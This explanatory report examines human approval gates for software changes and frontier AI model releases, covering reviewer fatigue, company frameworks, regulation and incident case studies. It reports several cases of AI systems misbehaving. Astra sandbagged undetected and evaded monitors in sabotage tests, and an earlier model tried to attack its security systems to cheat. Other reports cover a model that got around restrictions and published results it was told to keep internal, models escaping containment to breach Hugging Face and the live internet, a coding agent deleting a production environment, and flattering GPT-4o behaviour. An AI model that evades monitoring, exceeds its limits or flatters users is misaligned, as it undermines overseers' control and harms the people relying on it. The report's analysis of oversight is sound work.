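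Amazon has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells AI agents, and customers can use agents on a larger scale if nobody has to approve each step. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that one of these agents is a recruiter that conducts job interviews without human involvement. Brandwine also offered an analogy rather than measurements. He said that companies should still use human approval "judiciously", where they absolutely need it, and not at high speed. That would allow the senior-engineer reviews that Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says Amazon added after its March outages, though Amazon disputes this.

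Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic, like Amazon, was promoting an automated replacement for human approval. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and those who got through more than fifty requests may have been less careful from the start. Even so, a detection rate near 14% for plainly dangerous commands is very low.

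Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. This gap is consistent with the idea that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones, though it also arises partly because plans leave more room for disagreement than routine commands do.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their first. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even though the code apparently received less scrutiny.

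Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation but accept that the agents' code may have improved, since they had no direct measure of its quality. They interpret the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were making less effort, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Two of their other results count against better code as the explanation. The same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people, and a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If the agents had been steadily improving, there should have been a trend by date.

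Even developers who are generally careful seem to approve some agent actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, though heavy users may just hear about more incidents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

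### When several people check

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious way to catch faults that one tired reviewer misses. If two reviewers each noticed 70% of faults and worked independently, both would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they would notice 91%. Three would notice 97.3%. Organisations that require several signatures are relying on similar reasoning.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, questioned that reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after officials responded to the September 11 attacks by calling for more guards at American nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure. Any new guard might be working with the attackers. Guards may make less effort because they assume that a colleague will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks. The last two problems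 apply readily to software. Each approver may rely on the others, and the developer may test less thoroughly because so many people will check the work.

How much this matters depends on how fast individual effort falls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan by varying that assumption. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried instead a proportional loss of 15% or 5% for each extra guard. Treating a force as successful if at least one guard succeeds gives these results:

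| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, and the collapse comes only with larger numbers of guards. If losses are proportional, there is little or no collapse. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right for guards. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that infiltration could make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made infiltration worse. These findings follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of how people behave.

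Experiments on shared checking give mixed results. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or in pairs while doing other tasks. Paired participants who expected feedback only on the team's result checked less and each found 25% fewer failures, so a pair did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback worked as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better.

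Cymek's participants had only one task, and a second checker clearly helped. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Yet in the final block of images, pairs found about six of nine hidden letters on average, while people working alone found about three. In a separate experiment where second inspectors could not see the marks, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort. An organisation that wants two independent opinions could therefore ask approvers to record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. A software board does the opposite when it decides after learning that a teammate has approved the code and the automated tests have passed.

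Many hospitals have long required two nurses to verify high-risk drugs. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That 29% reduction is much smaller than two independent checks should achieve, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that it mattered clinically. A later systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether the two nurses checked independently, and two signatures on a form don't show whether they did.

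### Where a gate should help

A simple comparison brings these effects together. A gate is worth having when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × C + D

where *H* is the harm that a faulty release would do, *C* is the cost of wrongly stopping a sound proposal and *D* is the cost of making each proposal wait. *D* includes any harm from larger batches and late repairs.

Suppose a faulty release costs £100,000 and a wrongly stopped proposal costs £10,000. With the imaginary board's figures (4% faulty, 50% detection, 8% false alarms), the board prevents an average of £2,000 of harm per proposal and loses £768 to false alarms. It is worth having if the wait costs less than about £1,230 per proposal. If 40% of proposals were faulty, that limit would rise to about £19,500. But if the fault rate stayed at 4% and the reviewers' attention slipped so that they caught only 10% of faults, the board would prevent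 only £400 of harm per proposal. That is less than it loses to false alarms, so it would not be worth having even if it decided instantly.

The number of decisions affects detection, although it does not appear in the formula, because a board that can study each of two proposals a month cannot do the same for two hundred. An approval step should therefore help most when decisions are few, many proposals are faulty, reviewers can recognise the faults and delay does little harm. Routine software changes usually fail several of these conditions because they are numerous, mostly sound and often urgent. A bank replacing its core payment system once in a decade meets more of them.

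Developers also launch few major AI models, so the people who approve the launches have less reason to tire than someone clicking through hundreds of permission requests. The value of this approval step depends much more on whether the available tests can reveal a dangerous model, and on what the developer and its reviewers do with the time a delay gives them.

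## What must a frontier model pass before release today?

As of December 2026, developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. American and European rules require developers to assess risks, publish information and report serious incidents, but no regulator there has to approve a model before release. China, however, requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. In the West, the strictest release requirements are those companies set themselves, and senior managers make the final decision.

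### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI judges its models by its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

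The approval has five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker may find ways around refusals. They collect the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or testing by outside experts.
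3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board of directors can reverse it.

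For major releases, OpenAI then publishes the results and its reasons. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working as expected.

The advisory group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It resembles the board at Metro State that may only advise on high-impact changes. The overall process is still a heavyweight approval because a senior manager outside the team must agree.

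The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and the agreements under which OpenAI later restructured let the committee require the company to reduce risks.

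Many releases get a lighter check. A model that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold usually needs no extra safety measures, and OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested. The process as a whole is therefore closest to requiring approval only for high-risk changes, a practice that *Accelerate* found had no correlation with performance.

One clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The argument for the clause is that holding back a model achieves less when people can get the same help elsewhere. But a competitor's carelessness could lower OpenAI's standard just when OpenAI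 is under commercial pressure to release.

### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first applied the Critical rules in August 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

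There was strong evidence that Astra had dangerous abilities. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser that let it run commands on a user's computer. The user only had to open a file.

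OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In addition to the models' refusals, separate software screens requests, staff investigate suspicious accounts, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

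OpenAI had published its definition of a Critical model 16 months before it needed one, so it could not easily change the definition to suit Astra. The standard for safeguards was much less settled. The 2025 framework gives examples of adequate protection only for High models. For a Critical model, it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

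In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework but did not present a new version. Two weeks later, it concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient under the framework. It explained that the safeguards had to prevent misuse and contain harmful actions the model took on its own, but it gave no refusal rate or other score below which it would have held Astra back. It also did not report what the advisory group had recommended.

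On a sympathetic reading, OpenAI worked out the Critical standard during August, paused the work that fell short of it, and resumed once it had better protection. A critic could reply that the company wrote the standard while it had a finished product waiting. Either way, outsiders can check whether Astra crossed the capability threshold much more easily than whether its safeguards passed.

OpenAI released Astra despite a weakness it had disclosed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, and that the evasions happened mostly because testers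 asked for them. Still, the approval process starts from a Capabilities Report, which could be wrong if a model can hide its abilities.

### Reviews before staff use a model

OpenAI has begun adding checks during training and before internal use, partly because one of its research models escaped isolation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. OpenAI called safety cases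 "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes reviews between three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The advisory group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees the process.

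During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay past work by OpenAI's own coding agents. In one replay of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a fault could damage the systems that OpenAI uses to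 build and monitor later models.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models. After release, investigators look for misuse that spans several accounts. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the advisory group decides.

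Some of these safeguards continue to work between approvals. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for the most serious alerts, those that suggest a model has crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes it less important that an earlier review caught everything. The monitoring uses an estimated 20% of the computing power that goes into running the monitored models.

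OpenAI has also let outsiders into the process. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, as the company's first embedded assessors. They evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and how its models behave. Their findings give decision-makers a second source of evidence, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive still decides.

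### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back a model until its safeguards matched its abilities. The new version promises a delay only in narrower circumstances, and relies less on fixed criteria and more on published safety plans and risk reports issued every few months. This gives outsiders more to criticise but leaves the company freer to proceed. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions.

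Anthropic has since adopted stricter measures than the policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI models more powerful.

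Unlike the release pause, which depends on a condition, the wait lasts 14 days whatever the tests show. An advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody can argue their way out of it when a deadline is near. As with a delayed software change, its value depends on whether anyone tests the model during the wait.

These measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them at any time. Amodei argues that a responsible developer can influence its rivals because staff and customers reward good practice. He also wants Congress to turn some of these measures into law. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees. As at OpenAI, these outsiders may not be able to stop a release, but they can make it harder for managers to overlook bad news.

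Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which in the September 2025 version cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Staff regularly test models against alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, staff must prepare a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before the company makes the model generally available. For some abilities in AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

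That gives Google DeepMind's internal reviewers a clearer power to block a release than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the reviewers work for Google, and they must decide what counts as adequate for each model. All three developers have found it easier to define a dangerous ability in advance than sufficient protection against it.

### What the law adds

Under the US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order creates no licensing system, so officials who find a danger must persuade the developer to wait. Government tests could still add useful evidence to the developer's decision, since agencies know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not.

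California and the European Union impose binding duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its threshold is roughly the same as SB 53's (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

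OpenAI sorts most of these risks into three tiers and judges what risk would remain after safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptably high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without more safeguards. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Many approval boards lack this useful practice, which lets people know in advance what evidence should make them reconsider.

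OpenAI's duties continue after release. It considers every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it must report certain serious incidents to the authorities. It relies mainly on monitoring after release to address harmful manipulation because it considers earlier tests less suitable, so pre-release testing does little about that risk. The framework covers internal use in only some cases, such as when a model might get around oversight.

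California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns some company promises into legal obligations. OpenAI has designated its governance framework for this purpose. Its separate Preparedness Framework sometimes goes further than the law, so breaking its stricter rules would not necessarily be illegal. In Europe, a developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, but the Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model and can fine it for refusing.

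China's rules come closest to requiring external approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion. A national standard sets numerical pass marks, such as refusing at least 95% of a sample of questions that a service should refuse.

China's approval process has an outside decision-maker and clear criteria, but it mainly screens for forbidden content, including political content. A service could pass even if its underlying model had dangerous hacking abilities. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. China's system shows that a government can run approvals for hundreds of AI services, but it provides little evidence about whether such approvals would prevent a catastrophe.

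### How similar are these gates to a change advisory board?

OpenAI uses ordinary change approval as well as model reviews. For models at the High threshold, its Preparedness Framework requires a formal process for changing the company's systems, a plan for reversing changes, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. DORA's findings apply directly to that process, and peer review might satisfy the requirement.

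Releasing a model is less similar. The table compares a change advisory board with only those gates that include an approval, so it leaves out the American executive order and the duties in California and the EU.

| | Change advisory board | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | China's registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | Dozens to thousands | A few major models, plus some updates | A few major models, plus some updates | Hundreds of services |
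| Criteria fixed in advance | Few; members judge each plan | Yes for dangerous abilities, much less for safeguards | Partly | Yes, with numerical pass marks |
| Independence | Outside the team, inside the organisation | Company leaders decide; outsiders supply evidence | Company leaders or internal bodies decide | Government decides |
| Power to block | Usually, though some boards only advise | Chief executive and board of directors | Company leaders or internal bodies | Yes |
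| Reversibility | Usually high | High for access, low for harm already done | High for access, low for harm already done | High for access, low for harm already done |

Three of these differences weaken the analogy. Reviewers make only a few major decisions a year, so the evidence about tired reviewers and long queues matters less. Published thresholds for dangerous abilities give them a firmer standard than a general impression of a plan. The surveys counted failures that teams could repair, but some harm from a model is irreversible.

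The first of those differences may shrink. OpenAI says in its framework that it now releases better models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. If reviewers had to approve every update, they would work more like a weekly board. Leaving minor updates to automated tests would avoid this if the tests could detect when an update was not minor.

The batch-size problem also applies less to a new model, which is already a large release when it comes up for approval. Delay makes the next release larger only if the developer keeps adding to the model while it waits. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra and also held back its largest planned training run, so less new work could accumulate during the delay.

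Reviewers at OpenAI, like members of a change advisory board, belong to the organisation that wants the release, and they depend heavily on reports written by its staff. If the tests miss a danger, reviewers who read the reports carefully will probably miss it too. More senior reviewers would not solve this problem, but embedded assessors who run their own tests might.

Nobody knows how often these gates catch a dangerous model, either. OpenAI strengthened and delayed Astra before approving it, which suggests that the process affected the product, but the Hugging Face incident also gave the company reason to make those changes. The Preparedness Framework describes how testers can measure the monitors by training a deliberately hostile agent and counting how often the monitors catch it. It includes no comparable test of the advisory group, such as giving its members a report on a model with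 a known but hidden danger.

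## Which recorded AI incidents could an approval step have stopped?

Public databases of AI incidents cannot show how often approval steps work, because they list harms and leave out the models that developers held back. Individual cases are more useful. Of ten fairly well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, an approval step before a model's public release could clearly have stopped only one, and in that case OpenAI had such a step and released the model anyway. Reviewing ordinary changes to instructions, settings and code could have stopped several more.

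### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm linked to AI and files reports of the same event under one number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 events that the database added between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1618. Each event counts as one, however serious. The new entries include scammers who targeted a couple with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy, and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

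About half of the batch (76 entries) involves fraud, political influence campaigns, sexual imagery or other misuse of fake media and people's identities. A release gate could reduce such harm by requiring models to refuse to help with this misuse, but only if the wrongdoer used a model that had to pass the gate. Most of these entries' titles do not name the tool used.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a much larger count, with about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. Some of these are only warnings. The hazards it logged over a few days included a speech about foreign spies by China's minister of state security and a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development seems to have produced two entries.

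The monitor's totals are also hard to compare over time. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries. It warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. Its documentation gives the average number of new entries per day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

Recorded incidents have risen quickly. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the AI Incident Database's yearly count grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the website Globaia, there were 362 incidents in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

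This growth does not show that gates are failing, because the count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × chance of harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

If use tripled, the chance of harm per use halved, and the share of harms recorded in the database doubled, the number of recorded incidents would triple even though each use had become safer.

The share of incidents that reaches the database depends partly on where its editors look. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched older local coverage, and at least 12 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Searches like this one account for some of the increase from the 108 new entries Atherton counted in the three months to January 2026. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

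The OECD also reports incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks types of harm by their share of coverage. Using shares corrects for the growing number of stories about AI, but it still measures what journalists choose to cover. To test release gates, researchers would need to know how many models passed through one, how many did not, what harm followed in each group and how many models the gates stopped. Neither database has these figures.

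The databases also miss most trouble that occurs before release. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, and an earlier version classed only 2% of them as occurring before deployment, probably because outsiders see little of what happens then. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* reported in September 2026 that the company had disclosed the incidents and was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. All six incidents arose while OpenAI was training or testing unreleased models, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

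### A flattering update that passed review

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it far too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

The review's automated tests of the model's abilities and personality showed good results. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. A small group of ordinary users tried the update and liked it. Some of the in-house experts who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

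OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust good scores or the vague unease of a few experts. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". Its account does not name the people who made that decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most of the harm therefore lasted a few days, and OpenAI ended it by acting on what it learned from monitoring after release.

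Restoring the previous version may not have removed the danger completely. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt, and it dates the case to 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update.

The failure resembles the conflicts between changes that make large software releases risky. OpenAI had tested several changes to the model's training separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. One of the changes rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The small trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback, which may explain why it didn't reveal the problem.

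The experts' doubts proved right this time, but we don't know whether such doubts are a reliable reason to block a launch, because OpenAI doesn't say how often experts felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had similar doubts about every second update, blocking on those doubts would stop many good ones. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the scores look good. It also added tests for flattery, which are probably the more dependable improvement because they don't require a manager to overrule good results based on a feeling.

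### Grok's instructions

A developer can change how a model behaves without training or releasing a new one. Most chatbots follow a system prompt, which is text instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Editing a few lines of this prompt can change the chatbot's answers to millions of people within minutes.

Elon Musk's company xAI had trouble three times in 2025 with changes to the instructions for Grok, its chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. The company removed it after users pointed it out.

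In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process for such changes. It promised to publish the instructions, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, separate from the underlying model, that made Grok follow old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions encouraged it to match the tone of other people's posts and not to worry about causing offence. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update.

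An approval step that covered only new models would have missed all three changes. A colleague who read the new instruction in February or May would probably have objected, so peer review could have been enough to stop those two changes. xAI already had a review process in May, but one person could bypass it. Adding a more senior approver would not have helped unless xAI's software also blocked unapproved changes.

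The July failure would have been harder to catch by reading the instructions, because telling a chatbot to match the tone of a post looks fairly harmless until someone tries it on an abusive one. Running the changed chatbot on a few hundred real posts, including extremist ones, would have been a better check than another approval.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon had problems with AI-assisted changes before the outages of March 2026. In February, the Financial Times reported that a service cloud customers use to track their spending had been down for 13 hours in part of China the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the service's environment. Amazon's engineers normally need a second person's approval for such a change, but in this case they did not.

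Amazon attributed the December failure to user error, saying that the engineer had broader access than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. Even if that is right, a second person might have stopped the deletion. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which is the remedy DORA would recommend.

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a "trend of incidents", and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off such changes. A link between AI-assisted changes and the incidents would fit DORA's 2025 finding that AI use is associated with less stable delivery. Amazon disputes both the role of AI-written code and the new approval rule.

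Business Insider, which had seen internal documents, described a somewhat different measure. For 90 days, two people would have to review each change to about 335 of the most important systems. The reports and Amazon's denial are partly compatible if this review covered all changes to those systems, including those made without AI. It is also unclear whether the reviewers had to come from outside the team. If they did not, the measure was a stricter form of peer review rather than a heavyweight approval.

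According to Business Insider, the worst of the outages followed a change made without Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. If so, Amazon already had an approval step that might have prevented the six-hour checkout outage, but it needed to make that step harder to bypass, much as xAI did. A rule about AI-assisted changes would not have helped if, as Amazon says, the change contained no AI-written code.

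A senior reviewer could have been more useful in the incident with the outdated wiki, since they might have known the wiki was wrong. But senior staff could soon tire of approving so many AI-assisted changes. Limiting the damage any single change can do would help even when reviewers miss a mistake, and it would address the cause that Amazon itself stresses.

Amazon does not appear to have published incident figures from before and after March, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra review reduced incidents. Fewer incidents that spring would not have proved that it did, because four severe incidents in one week is presumably far above Amazon's average, and the following weeks would probably have been better even if the company had changed nothing. The 90 days of extra review would have ended in June, so a useful comparison would now cover the periods before, during and after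 it.

Amazon has not become more cautious about AI tools in general. In October, Terkowitz published a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), urging engineers to apply AI in their daily work as soon as possible. Terkowitz writes that the company should judge AI use by long-term outcomes, but concedes that these can take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Anyone trying to measure the effect of Amazon's extra reviews would face the same difficulties.

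### Incidents before public release

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 mostly involved models that the public could not yet use. One model, which could work on a problem alone for very long periods, went through OpenAI's usual tests before a limited group of staff began using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff then saw kinds of misbehaviour those tests had missed. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models had given up.

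In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on asked for public submissions. The model got past its restrictions and published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own entries. The leak did little damage, but pausing the model could not undo it.

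OpenAI paused staff access, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, though the replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

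The approval step before internal use therefore missed the problem, but it had allowed only limited access, which made the problem easier to contain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that checks before deployment may not prevent every incident, partly because some abilities emerge unexpectedly afterwards.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened at an earlier stage, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full capabilities. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. A release gate could not have prevented the break-in, because the tests were part of finding out how dangerous the models were.

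OpenAI's monitoring was also incomplete at that time. In August, the company acknowledged that it had focused on staff use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every training or test run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to these runs for its more capable models.

On 20 September, a research model in training reached a public chatbot on the internet, although it was supposed to access only a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

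OpenAI had in effect reviewed this danger beforehand. Its safety case for the run "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring worked as assumed, but detection was of limited use while the model could keep running. A reviewer who had asked for a live test of both the network restrictions and the shutdown might have found the two faults before the incident.

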